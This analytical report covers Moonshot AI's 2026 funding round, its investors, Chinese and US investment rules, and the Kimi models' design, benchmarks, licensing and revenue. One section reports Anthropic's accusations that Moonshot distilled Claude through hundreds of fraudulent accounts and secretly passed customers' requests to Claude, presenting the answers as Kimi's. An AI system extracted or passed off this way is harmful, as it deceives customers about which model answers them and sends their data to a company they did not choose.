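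What the state funds' involvement means depends heavily on how much they invested. Cheng wrote of China's "national team" gathering around a few AI companies, and several state investors in one company do look like policy. But a state fund can also take a very small stake. Sina reports that the National AI Industry Investment Fund paid about 980 million yuan ($144 million) for 0.28 percent of DeepSeek. If the Beijing and Shanghai funds invested on a similar scale, together they supplied perhaps a tenth of Moonshot's round. If they were the largest investors, the state financed a good part of it. The published reports are consistent with either possibility.

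Wang Peng told Cheng that state investors value technological self-sufficiency as well as profit, and that they bring computing power, data and industrial connections along with their capital. He gave the example of DeepSeek's reported move to Huawei's AI chips, but did not cite a comparable arrangement at Moonshot. The rules on foreign money are a more direct explanation for the many Chinese investors, and may have mattered more than any partnership.

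Some of the $1.8 billion may also have come from existing shareholders. Bloomberg's report of 19 May, in etnet's version, lists Alibaba, Tencent and the venture firms 5Y Capital (五源), IDG, HongShan, Capital Today and ZhenFund as investors, and Cheng adds the social media platform Xiaohongshu. Neither says which of them invested again in May. ifeng's *月之暗面“金主”再募5亿美元，重仓中国AI* (2026) reports that another early backer, Monolith, has put more money into Moonshot several times, but gives no dates. Monolith raised $289 million in 2025 for all its investments, so it is unlikely to have supplied much of the $1.8 billion.

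The buyers are hard to identify from public records such as China's company register. On 9 July ifeng Tech reported new shareholders in Moonshot's main Chinese company, including a Shanghai fund linked to the national social security fund and a Shenzhen fund from the Hexie (和谐) family, which IDG runs. The company's registered capital rose from 1 million yuan to about 1.524 million. If new shareholders account for the whole increase, they hold 34 percent of the Chinese company, more than three times what Moonshot sold in May. The change must therefore cover more than the buyers in that round. Most likely, earlier investors were moving their holdings from the offshore parent into the Chinese company as part of the reorganization. This may also explain Qichacha's unexplained "Series E" of 30 June, which included IDG Capital and funds from Shanghai and Shenzhen.

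A stock-exchange prospectus must disclose who owns the company, which would normally answer much of this question, but Moonshot's reported application to list in Hong Kong is confidential.

### Alibaba and Tencent

Alibaba owned far more of the company than Long-Z, the investor named in the headlines. The table shows how the later rounds diluted Alibaba's original 36 percent stake, assuming it neither bought nor sold shares. For the two $700 million rounds, the table uses valuations of $10 billion and $12 billion, the ends of the range in a February 2026 DoNews headline, and treats both as post-money.

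| Round | Share of the company sold | Alibaba's original stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 40% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 9% | 33% |
| Series C, end of 2025 | 12% | 29% |
| First $700 million, early 2026 | 7% | 27% |
| Second $700 million, early 2026 | 6% | 25% |
| May 2026 | 10% | 23% |

Alibaba bought more shares in several of these rounds. DoNews reports that it backed a $700 million round in February 2026 with Tencent, so its actual stake after May was probably above 23 percent. New shares for employees, or any sale by Alibaba, would lower that figure a little. To keep a quarter of the company through the May round, Alibaba would have had to buy a quarter of the new shares for $500 million. That is more than twice what Long-Z reportedly paid, and the press would probably have covered a purchase that large.

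Dilution would also have reduced Meituan's early stake. Each percentage point that its investment arm owned before February 2024 would have shrunk to less than 0.4 of a point by the end of the May round. Meituan would have needed about 2.6 percent at the start for its old shares to match the 1 percent that Long-Z bought in 2026.

Alibaba's potential gains are also the best documented, because it sells Moonshot computing power. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 31 July that the two companies have an agreement for Moonshot to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips. Those chips provide a key portion of the computing power behind the Kimi models, and Alibaba expects companies it invests in to use its cloud. The report relies on unnamed sources, but Alibaba's response partly supports it. According to The Next Web, Alibaba denied supplying Nvidia's H200, the chip the sources named, but did not deny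 the agreement.

Alibaba's investment in Moonshot was already tied to its cloud business in 2024, when part of the investment reportedly took the form of computing vouchers. Gulf News reported at the time that Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said the cloud unit hosted half of China's generative AI companies. Alibaba could therefore gain from the May round without investing in it. Its percentage stake in Moonshot shrank by about a tenth, but a customer of its cloud business received $2 billion. It is unknown how much of that money went to Alibaba. The agreement may also have been made after the round, since the Reuters report came almost three months later.

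Alibaba is helping a competitor to its own family of models, Qwen. It owns a large part of Moonshot and rents it the machines it needs, and The Next Web reports that Moonshot's K3 now outperforms the Qwen models. The arrangement can still make commercial sense if the cloud revenue and the rising value of its Moonshot shares outweigh the loss of Qwen customers, but the managers responsible for Qwen may disagree.

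Tencent's stake is harder to estimate because the reports give the size of the August 2024 round but not Tencent's part of it. Even if Tencent had supplied the whole $300 million, it would have received 9 percent of the company, which later rounds would have diluted to about 6 percent by the end of May 2026. Tencent also bought more in the Series C and in February 2026. IDG put $150 million into the Series C, and the remaining $350 million, which bought 8 percent of Moonshot, was split among Tencent, Alibaba, Wang Huiwen and any other investors.

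Reports on Tencent's investment mention no cloud agreement like Alibaba's. Like Alibaba, Tencent was helping to finance a rival, since its assistant Yuanbao competes with Kimi for users. Both companies had also joined a 2023 round of more than $300 million for Zhipu, another Chinese developer of large models. For both, Moonshot was one of several bets on which Chinese model would succeed.

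## How did Chinese and American rules shape who could invest?

Chinese and American rules probably kept new American investors out of Moonshot AI's May 2026 round, and they made Chinese money easier to accept than foreign money. They are a weaker explanation for why nearly all the named investors were Chinese, because earlier investor lists were similar and Chinese investors had more than enough money to fill the round.

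### The company in the Cayman Islands

Most of Moonshot's early investors did not own shares in the Beijing company that develops Kimi. They owned shares in a holding company in the Cayman Islands that stood above it. An offshore structure of this sort usually works as follows:

1. The founders register a company in the Cayman Islands, and investors buy its shares in dollars.
2. The Cayman company sets up a subsidiary in China.
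3. Where Chinese law allows foreign ownership, the subsidiary owns the business. Where it does not, the founders own the business on paper and sign contracts that give the subsidiary control of it and a claim on its profits.
4. When the Cayman company lists on a stock exchange or finds a buyer, the investors sell their shares outside mainland China.

Bankers call companies with such a structure red chips. A Chinese business controlled by contract is a variable interest entity, or VIE, and The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing* reports that Moonshot used this version of the structure. The registered shareholders of a VIE may not be the people who get its profits. According to Caixin's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026), Yang Zhilin held 78.968 percent of the Chinese company, although by then Alibaba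 alone probably had about a quarter of Moonshot. Alibaba's stake was in the Cayman company, which had raised more than $2.2 billion from investors including Alibaba, Tencent, HongShan, Xiaohongshu and Meituan.

Start-ups used the structure mainly because foreign investors wanted it. Dollar funds typically invest in Chinese companies incorporated offshore, according to Khaleej Times' *Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny* (2026), and listing abroad let companies raise more foreign capital with fewer cumbersome rules. It also helped investors get their money out, since China restricts currency transfers from the mainland.

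The contracts also got round limits on foreign ownership. China caps foreign ownership at 50 percent for companies providing most types of value-added telecoms services, a category that includes many internet businesses. A draft prospectus that another company filed in Hong Kong in April 2026 describes this cap and a pilot scheme, begun in 2024, that lifts it for some services in Beijing and three other places. According to Caixin, rules on data security, privacy and algorithms also leave the legal status of foreign investment in large language models unclear.

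### Beijing turns against offshore structures

Chinese regulators had tolerated these arrangements for decades. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are all registered in the Cayman Islands, as The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures* points out. From March 2023, companies with offshore parents needed clearance from China's securities regulator before listing abroad, but the regulator kept clearing them. In March 2026 it confirmed that it had told some of them to unwind their structures first.

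The effect shows up in a count of Hong Kong listings cleared by the regulator, which 王, 张 and colleagues (2026), in *2026年上半年境内企业赴境外上市小结*, compiled for the law firm Han Kun:

| Company to be listed | Cleared in 2025 | Cleared January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese company itself | 102 | 86 |
| An offshore parent that owns the business | 22 | 1 |
| An offshore parent that controls it by contract | 7 | 1 |

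The share of companies with offshore parents fell from 22 percent to 2 percent. In the first half of 2026, companies listing directly waited a median of 187 days, while the only offshore case that could be timed took 344 days.

The law still permits offshore structures. However, regulators increasingly ask companies why they need an offshore parent and may informally tell them to give it up, according to *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Withers. 王 and colleagues write that, from 1 July, a new regulation on outbound investment gave regulators firmer legal grounds to examine how companies had set up these structures.

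Accounts of Beijing's motive vary. Reuters' sources, in Khaleej Times, said that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, was worried about poor oversight of how these companies spent the money they raised by listing. The Decoder, relaying The Information, attributes the change partly to the case of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta announced a deal to buy it for about $2 billion. The case showed how a foreign buyer could acquire technology developed in China by buying a company registered elsewhere. On 27 April 2026 Beijing ordered the parties to undo the deal. According to Withers, this was the first time it had publicly blocked a foreign acquisition under its current security-review rules.

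A more direct restriction on Moonshot's fundraising had come to light three days earlier. According to Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal*, the NDRC and other agencies had told several private technology companies in the preceding weeks to reject US capital in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. A person familiar with the matter said one of them was Moonshot, which was then negotiating the May round.

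This guidance went well beyond the published security-review rules. For important technology companies outside the defence sector, those rules require a filing when a foreign investor takes more than half the shares or gains significant influence over the business. The buyers in Moonshot's May round together received about 10 percent, so an American fund taking 1 percent would not normally have had to file. According to Bloomberg, the guidance had no minimum stake. But Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and its description does not explain how a company should trace the "origin" of a fund's money.

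### Moving the shareholders to Beijing

Moonshot first tried to keep its offshore structure by seeking an exemption, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). In April it was still undecided, according to The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure*. StepFun, a Shanghai rival with many state shareholders, had already chosen to unwind. Unwinding would be harder for Moonshot because it would have to renegotiate the exit and redemption rights attached to all the money it had raised offshore.

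Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) reported that Moonshot emailed shareholders in the week of 18 May, less than two weeks after the round became public, to say it would begin dismantling its Cayman structure. Under the basic plan, Moonshot would buy back the investors' Cayman shares, the investors would put the money into the main Chinese company, and the Cayman company would be wound up, according to wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

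Suppose Long-Z had paid $200 million for 1 percent of the Cayman company. It would get the $200 million back and pay it into the Chinese company for 1 percent of that company. Leaving aside taxes and fees, neither Long-Z nor Moonshot would be richer or poorer.

Older investments are harder to buy out because their value has risen so much. The shares Alibaba bought in 2024 cost about $0.8 billion. By May 2026 they were probably about 23 percent of Moonshot, and they were worth $4.6 billion at that month's price. Moonshot had raised only about $5.5 billion in total, so it could hardly have bought out Alibaba and everyone else at full value unless it did so in stages and reused the money as it came back.

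A buyback at the original cost would need much less cash. But to keep everyone's percentage the same, the Chinese company would then have to charge Alibaba about $35 million for each 1 percent and a May investor $200 million. Accounts of the plan do not give the prices. 钛媒体's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026) lists the treatment of old valuations among the main difficulties, along with tax, moving dollars across borders, and how investors will sell.

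Foreign investors did not have to leave. CnTechPost reports that Moonshot planned a joint venture open to foreign backers so that its dollar funds could keep their investments. By August there were two possible routes, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Многословный (2026) in *ИИ-стартап Moonshot AI отложил выход на биржу из-за требований Пекина*. Foreign investors could set up their own investment companies inside China, or cash in their old stakes and return through new Chinese entities. Moonshot had notified the investors but had not made a final decision. The plan reported in November resembles the second route, and 钛媒体 says that investors may still be able to make dollar deals through entities outside the mainland.

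A joint venture could run into the ownership limits that the contracts had avoided. From February 2024 to May 2026, investors bought stakes totalling about 62 percent of Moonshot, after allowing for dilution. If most of these investors counted as foreign and the 50 percent cap applied to Kimi, foreign holdings would exceed the cap. Beijing's pilot scheme may remove the problem, depending on which licences Moonshot needs. Even without a cap, foreign shareholders would face other restrictions. Kenny How, of a Hong Kong securities industry association, told Reuters that they would be subject to mainland currency controls and could not sell for 12 months after a listing.

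The restructuring took longer than Moonshot had hoped. It was under way by 8 June, according to 星岛头条's *内地AI独角兽月之暗面据报筹20亿美元 估值半年飙7倍 料赴港IPO* (2026). In July the company aimed to finish by the end of that month, according to The Business Times' *China’s Moonshot AI in talks on pre-IPO funds at US$50 billion value*. One part was done on time, as the Taiwanese news site udn reported on 30 July that the Chinese operating company had become a joint-stock company, a necessary step towards selling shares to the public. But in mid-November the Wall Street Journal still described the restructuring as close to completion. Caixin had estimated that a full unwinding would take six to twelve months, so the July target was optimistic.

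### Which shares did the May investors buy?

Reports of the May round do not specify whether the buyers received Cayman shares or shares in the Chinese company. Anyone who signed by 7 May more likely received Cayman shares, since Moonshot had not yet told its shareholders that it would unwind the Cayman structure. In July, Bloomberg's sources described the unwinding as "paving the way for the domestic fundraising", which suggests that earlier rounds had not been wholly domestic.

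The state-backed buyers may have invested onshore rather than offshore. A mainland company that buys a stake abroad must register the outbound investment with the authorities or get their approval, according to another company's draft prospectus from June 2026. Caixin mentions these approvals as one reason an offshore structure was a problem for StepFun. China Mobile and the Beijing AI Industry Fund could have avoided this requirement by buying onshore, unless they used money they already held abroad. The new shareholders that had appeared in Moonshot's Chinese company by July may include such buyers.

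The round was probably mixed, with dollar investors buying Cayman shares to exchange later and state funds buying directly into the Chinese company. Contracts could have allowed for this, since Withers says that in 2025 investors began signing deal documents that provided for either an offshore or a direct listing. A mixed round might have taken longer to close.

### What American law allowed

American funds also had to consider the US Treasury's Outbound Investment Rule, which took effect on 2 January 2025. According to Withers' summary, the rule covers investments by US persons in semiconductors, quantum technology and certain kinds of AI in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao. It bans deals that directly threaten national security, such as investments in certain advanced chip designs or specific AI applications. Investors may make other deals in these fields but must notify the Treasury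 after closing.

The American rule banned some investments in Chinese AI developers and required investors to report others to the Treasury. A fund had to decide for itself which applied, because the Treasury does not review deals beforehand or give investors advance guidance. A mistake can lead to civil penalties, and a wilful violation to criminal ones. Anyone considering an investment in Moonshot would have needed a legal opinion on how the company trained its models and what the models were for.

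Congress later passed a law on outbound investment. The Indian Express' *China to curb US investment in tech companies* also mentions American restrictions imposed in early 2026 on investment in certain Chinese AI, semiconductor and quantum companies.

In spring 2025 the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark led a $75 million round in Manus, an AI company founded in China, and the US Treasury began investigating whether the investment had broken the restrictions. American venture investors evidently still wanted to buy into such companies after the rule took effect, but the investigation gave other funds a good reason to hesitate.

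HSG, the venture firm also known as HongShan, is harder to classify. China Money Network identifies it as the former Sequoia Capital China. HSG invested in Moonshot before the American rule took effect, but American pension funds and endowments have been major backers of China-focused venture funds, according to The Indian Express. If HSG invests their money, the American rule raises the question of whether they are investing in Moonshot through HSG. The Chinese guidance raises a similar question about whether HSG's dollars come from the US.

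Bloomberg's sources said in May that the restructuring would not affect Moonshot's access to dollar funds for now. But the buyback could raise both questions about HSG again, because a shareholder who puts money into the Chinese company is at least formally making a new investment.

### Do the rules explain the investor list?

The timing suggests that the rules had some effect. The NDRC's guidance reached Moonshot during the negotiations. To join, an American fund would have needed Beijing's explicit approval and confidence that the deal was legal under American law. Few funds would have tried to get both within a few weeks.

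However, the investors named in Moonshot's earlier rounds were also Chinese companies or China-focused venture firms. Alibaba, HongShan and Tencent all invested in 2024, before the American rule took effect and well before the Chinese guidance. The bigger change in 2026 was that state-backed shareholders joined the venture firms and internet companies that had invested through the Cayman Islands. Beijing's campaign against offshore structures helps explain this change, because moving onshore makes it easier for state funds to invest.

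Chinese capital was also plentiful. DeepSeek's round in June was almost four times the size of Moonshot's in May. In November DeepSeek raised at least another 100 billion yuan, or nearly $15 billion, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权*. The 31 new partners in the vehicle that bought the shares were mostly Chinese companies and funds. They included Tencent and the battery maker CATL, as well as Long-Z, China Mobile and CPE, which had all joined Moonshot's May round.

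DeepSeek's fundraising shows that a leading Chinese AI company could raise several times Moonshot's $2 billion almost entirely in China. But DeepSeek raised its money in the same political climate, so we can't tell from its investor list whom it would have chosen in a freer market. Without restrictions, one or two American investors might have joined Moonshot's round, but Long-Z and CPE would still have had good reasons to invest.

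## What could the Kimi models do that customers would pay for?

When investors agreed on the price in May 2026, Moonshot AI's newest models were Kimi K2.5, released in January, and K2.6, released on 20 April. Moonshot promoted both mainly for writing software and for long tasks in which the model uses a browser, a code editor and other tools on its own. By Moonshot's figures, K2.6 was about as good at this work as leading American models, and its design made it cheap to run for its size. But anyone could download it for free, and its licence did not require other companies to pay Moonshot when they sold access to it.

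### A trillion parameters, 32 billion at a time

Both models descend from Kimi K2. K2 Thinking added reasoning in November 2025, and K2.5 added images the following January (Willison, 2026, *Kimi K2.5*). To make K2.5, Moonshot trained K2 further on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. K2.6 has the same architecture as K2.5, so its gains presumably came from more or better training.

That architecture is a mixture of experts. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token it reads or writes. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, the model has 61 layers, and 60 of them contain experts. Each of the 60 has 384 experts to choose from, of which the router picks eight, plus one shared expert that every token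 passes through. The card also gives the experts' dimensions, which is enough to check the headline numbers (assuming the shared expert is the same size as the others):

- one expert: 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 ≈ 44 million parameters
- all experts: 44 million × 385 × 60 ≈ 1.02 trillion
- experts used for one token: 44 million × 9 × 60 ≈ 24 billion

Moonshot says the model uses 32 billion parameters per token. About 8 billion of these are in parts used for every token, such as the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the ones before it.

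Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter. K2.6 therefore needs about 64 billion operations per token, while a dense model with a trillion parameters would need 2 trillion, about 31 times as many. K2.6 also activates a smaller share of its parameters than other developers' models with the same design. Its share is 3.2 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 27.7 percent for the older Mixtral 8x22B, according to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog.

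ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6* points out that the saving is in computation, not memory. The next token may need different experts, so all trillion parameters have to stay loaded. Moonshot stores each weight in four bits, or half a byte, so the weights take up about 500 gigabytes, far more than one AI chip can hold. A host with thousands of customers can spread the cost of that memory over all their requests, but a company running the model for a few dozen employees needs just as much memory and leaves the chips idle most of the day.

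### Pictures, swarms and 13-hour jobs

K2.5 could work from pictures and video as well as text. In one demonstration in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, the model rebuilds a website from a video of it. The other main new feature was the "agent swarm", in which the model divides a task among up to 100 copies of itself, which work at the same time and take up to 1,500 steps in total. Moonshot offered this as a trial on its website, with free credits for customers on its more expensive subscriptions.

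A model does not readily learn to delegate. Moonshot found that the orchestrator, the copy in charge, tended to fall back on doing everything itself. Rewarding it for creating sub-agents risked the opposite failure, in which it created many of them without dividing the work sensibly. So Moonshot trained the orchestrator on a reward with three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (creating sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the result)

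Moonshot gradually reduced the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only the result counted. It also measured the length of a job by its "critical steps", which are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent at each stage. If the orchestrator takes 5 steps and 100 sub-agents take 15 each, the job involves 1,505 steps but only 20 critical ones. Real tasks divide less evenly, and Moonshot reports that swarms finished wide web searches 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent.

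A swarm mainly saves customers time. It also raised K2.5's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, from 74.9 to 78.4 percent. But Moonshot charges by the token and every sub-agent uses tokens, so a swarm may well cost more than a single agent.

K2.6 raised the limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. Moonshot's wording suggests that the 4,000 steps are a total for the whole swarm, which would average about 13 per sub-agent with all 300 running, though The Decoder reports 4,000 steps for each sub-agent.

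Moonshot's launch post, also titled *Kimi K2.6*, focuses more on long coding jobs. In the longest, the model spent 13 hours improving exchange-core, an eight-year-old open-source program that matches buy and sell orders in financial markets. It tried 12 strategies, changed more than 4,000 lines of code and raised one measure of the program's speed from 0.43 to 1.24 million transactions a second. In another run of more than 12 hours, it wrote software in Zig, a little-used programming language, to run a small AI model on a Mac. It raised the output from about 15 to 193 tokens a second over 14 rounds of changes. Moonshot also says that one of its teams left an agent based on K2.6 to monitor its systems and respond to incidents for five days.

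A freelance programmer could charge a good deal for work like this. But Moonshot chose the examples, and the post does not give the number of similar runs that failed. Claw Eval, a test in the model card, is a better guide to reliability because it reports results over three attempts at each task. K2.6 succeeded at least once on 80.9 percent of the tasks and all three times on 62.3 percent. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were 82.4 and 70.4 percent. The two models could do nearly the same share of the tasks, but Claude succeeded more consistently.

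### The scores, and who measured them

The table shows some of the scores, in percent, that Moonshot published for K2.6. An asterisk marks a rival's score that Moonshot measured itself.

| Test | Task | K2.5 | K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix problems in real software | 50.7 | 58.6 | 57.7 | 53.4 | 54.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work through a command line | 50.8 | 66.7 | 65.4* | 65.4 | 68.5 |
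| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts online | 74.9 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 85.9 |
| APEX-Agents | Carry out professional office work | 11.5 | 27.9 | 33.3 | 33.0 | 32.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions | 50.2 | 54.0 | 52.1 | 53.0 | 51.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Answer expert questions | 30.1 | 34.7 | 39.8 | 40.0 | 44.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 87.6 | 90.5 | 92.8 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
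| MMMU-Pro | Answer questions about images | 78.5 | 79.4 | 81.2 | 73.9 | 83.0* |

K2.6 was competitive at coding and at tasks that involve tools. It was weaker at pure reasoning, where GPT-5.4 and Gemini beat it on all five tests in Moonshot's full list. It lost to GPT-5.4 on every vision test but beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all of them. K2.6 improved greatly on K2.5 in three months, especially in office work, but it still failed nearly three quarters of the office tasks.

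Moonshot measured all of Kimi's scores itself and took most of the rival models' scores from their developers' reports. It ran K2.6 on the SWE-Bench tests in its own software framework, which affects the results, so the 0.9-point lead over GPT-5.4 may mean little. The choice of rivals also slightly favored Kimi. The table used an older Anthropic model, even though Anthropic had already announced Claude Opus 4.7 and Moonshot took some scores from that model's documentation.

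Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests, ranked K2.6 a little lower relative to the American models. K2.6 scored 54 on the company's Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. That was the best score among open-weight models, but OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 60. The results support Moonshot's claim to lead the open-weight field, but not a claim to match the best closed models.

### Who was using Kimi?

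OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to many competing hosts, ranks models by the number of tokens they process there. Its customers can switch models with almost no effort, so a high rank is good evidence that developers like a model at its price. But the ranking leaves out subscribers to the Kimi app, developers who buy directly from Moonshot, and companies that run the weights themselves. It also counts tokens rather than dollars, which favours cheap models and those used for long agent jobs.

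Some of the most important use therefore doesn't appear in such rankings. Cursor, an American company that makes a popular tool for programmers, built its Composer 2 model on K2.5. According to Digital Applied, Lee Robinson of Cursor wrote on 20 March that only about a quarter of the computing for the final model had gone into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Cursor's choice was an endorsement from a demanding customer, although it wanted a starting point more than a finished product.

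The licence, however, did not oblige Cursor to pay for K2.5. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) quotes the clause that Moonshot added to the standard free licence for K2. It requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to prominently display the name "Kimi K2". Cursor's annualized revenue had reportedly passed $1 billion in November 2025, or more than $80 million a month, so an equivalent clause for K2.5 would have applied to it. Digital Applied called Cursor's compliance an unresolved question, but even full compliance would have brought Moonshot only publicity.

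### Why pay for a free download?

Few customers own the hardware that a trillion-parameter model needs. The Dell servers listed as compatible with K2.6 are large machines built around data-centre chips from Nvidia or AMD. Suppose, with an invented price, that a suitable server costs $400,000. At the API prices for K3, Moonshot's next model, a company that sends in a billion tokens a month and gets back 100 million would pay:

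- input: 1,000 million tokens × $3 per million = $3,000
- output: 100 million tokens × $15 per million = $1,500

The monthly bill is $4,500, so the server would take more than seven years to pay for itself, even without counting electricity and staff. A company with a hundred times the traffic would pay $450,000 a month and could sensibly buy several servers. Privacy can also justify the expense, for instance if a bank doesn't want to send its documents to a company in Beijing.

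Moonshot faces harder competition from other companies that host its models. Under the K2 licence, a cloud company could download the model, sell access to it for less than Moonshot charged and keep all the revenue. Unlike Moonshot, it didn't have to recover the cost of training the model.

Moonshot had some advantages over those hosts. For K2.6, only the official API accepted video. Other hosts can set up a model badly and get worse answers from the same weights, so Moonshot publishes a tool for checking them and recommends its own API to anyone who wants to reproduce its scores. A subscription to the Kimi app or Kimi Code, its programming tool, includes software and computing power that do not come with the weights. Another competent host could match most of these advantages.

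Moonshot tightened its licence terms with K3, which it announced on 16 July and released for download on 27 July. The K3 licence requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement. This requirement covers far more companies than K2's clause on displaying the name, because it applies at $20 million of revenue in a year rather than in a single month. The threshold counts the revenue of the entire corporate group, so a big cloud company cannot avoid it by keeping its AI service small. Companies that use K3 internally still pay nothing, according to the newsletter Interconnected.

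Exploring ChatGPT, another newsletter, says Reuters reported that Moonshot was asking for up to 30 percent of revenue in some of these agreements. At 30 percent, a host that charged $15 for a million output tokens would owe Moonshot $4.50. The newsletter adds that the Chinese IT company Chinasoft International has disclosed a revenue-sharing deal. Willison found seven providers offering K3 on OpenRouter on the day of its release, most of them at Moonshot's own price. One would expect this if hosts had to share their revenue, though first-day prices may not last.

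Investors in the May round could not count on this income, because the model then on sale, K2.6, had the older type of licence. Interconnected points out that the US government was debating ways to block or discourage the use of Chinese open-weight models. Washington would find it hard to stop people from using files they had already downloaded, but a drawback of the new clause is that the government could more easily forbid American cloud companies to sign contracts with Moonshot.

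### The accusations about Claude

In February 2026, less than a month after the release of K2.5, Anthropic accused Moonshot of using Claude's answers to improve its own models. Training one model on the output of another is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic objected to covert use by a competitor. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes to Moonshot more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, made through hundreds of fraudulent accounts, and makes similar accusations against DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer. None of the three had responded when TechInformed published its report.

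Anthropic says that details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is fairly specific, but only Anthropic has the full records, and it competes with Moonshot and has long supported controls on exports of AI chips to China. It is hard to say how much Kimi would have gained. A few million exchanges contain very little text compared with the 15 trillion tokens in K2.5's additional training, but good examples of a skill can improve a model far more than the same amount of ordinary text. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) cites the company's own research showing that fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected can improve a model significantly.

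On 22 July, after K3 appeared, White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's output was used in K3, and that researchers disagreed about whether the release dates left enough time to distil it. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that other researchers also objected to the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

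Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that K3's training data contained a lot of text written by Claude. But the finding doesn't show how that text got there, because people have also published many of Claude's answers on the web.

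Anthropic's second accusation, in September, was potentially worse for Moonshot's business. Anthropic said that Moonshot had secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic counted nearly 300,000 such requests in one instance, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Anthropic believes that Moonshot then trained its own models on the answers. If this is true, some customers were judging Kimi partly by a rival model's answers, and their data went to a company they had not chosen. Moonshot declined to comment. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation by Chinese companies had "no factual or legal basis".

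### From K3 to K3.1 Pro

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2.6. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Customers evidently wanted it. The Insider reports that within days of the launch, Moonshot ran short of computing power and temporarily stopped accepting new users.

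K3.1 Pro followed in the autumn at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3 and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison. Moonshot also offered a version that ran two to three times faster for twice the price, so customers could pay extra for speed even though the weights were due to be free by 4 November. At its launch, Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro a score of 55, three points behind Opus 5.5, the only model ahead of it, and two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. (Artificial Analysis revises its index from time to time, so this 55 is not comparable with K2.6's 54 in the spring.)

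## What does $200 million of annualized revenue mean?

In April 2026 Moonshot AI's revenue was running at a little over $16.7 million a month. Twelve months at that rate would bring in the $200 million of annualized recurring revenue (ARR) cited in reports of the May round. Moonshot had almost certainly never earned that much in an actual year. The figure came from one of the investors and from an adviser to some of them, and neither gave Moonshot's costs. At its two listed Chinese rivals, the direct cost of providing the service has recently used up about three quarters of revenue or more, before research spending.

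### Who supplied the number

Huafeng Capital gave the $200 million figure in its statement of 7 May. Bloomberg, Jiemian and the TechCrunch article reposted in iAfrica's *China's Moonshot AI Raises $2 Billion at $20 Billion Valuation* (2026) all attribute it to Huafeng. Wang Xinyu, the Long-Z partner, gave the same figure for April and $100 million for early March. Zhang attributes the growth between March and April to paid subscribers and API calls.

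Huafeng and Wang probably shouldn't count as independent sources. Neither could measure Moonshot's sales from outside, so both presumably relied on what the company showed investors during the negotiations. A fund about to pay more than $200 million would normally check such figures, which makes them more credible, but both sources also had an interest in publicity.

The March figure has some earlier support. On 30 March, more than five weeks before the round became public, Jiemian reported from unnamed sources that ARR had passed $100 million early that month, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). (Moonshot was already looking for money at the time, so these sources may also have had something to sell.)

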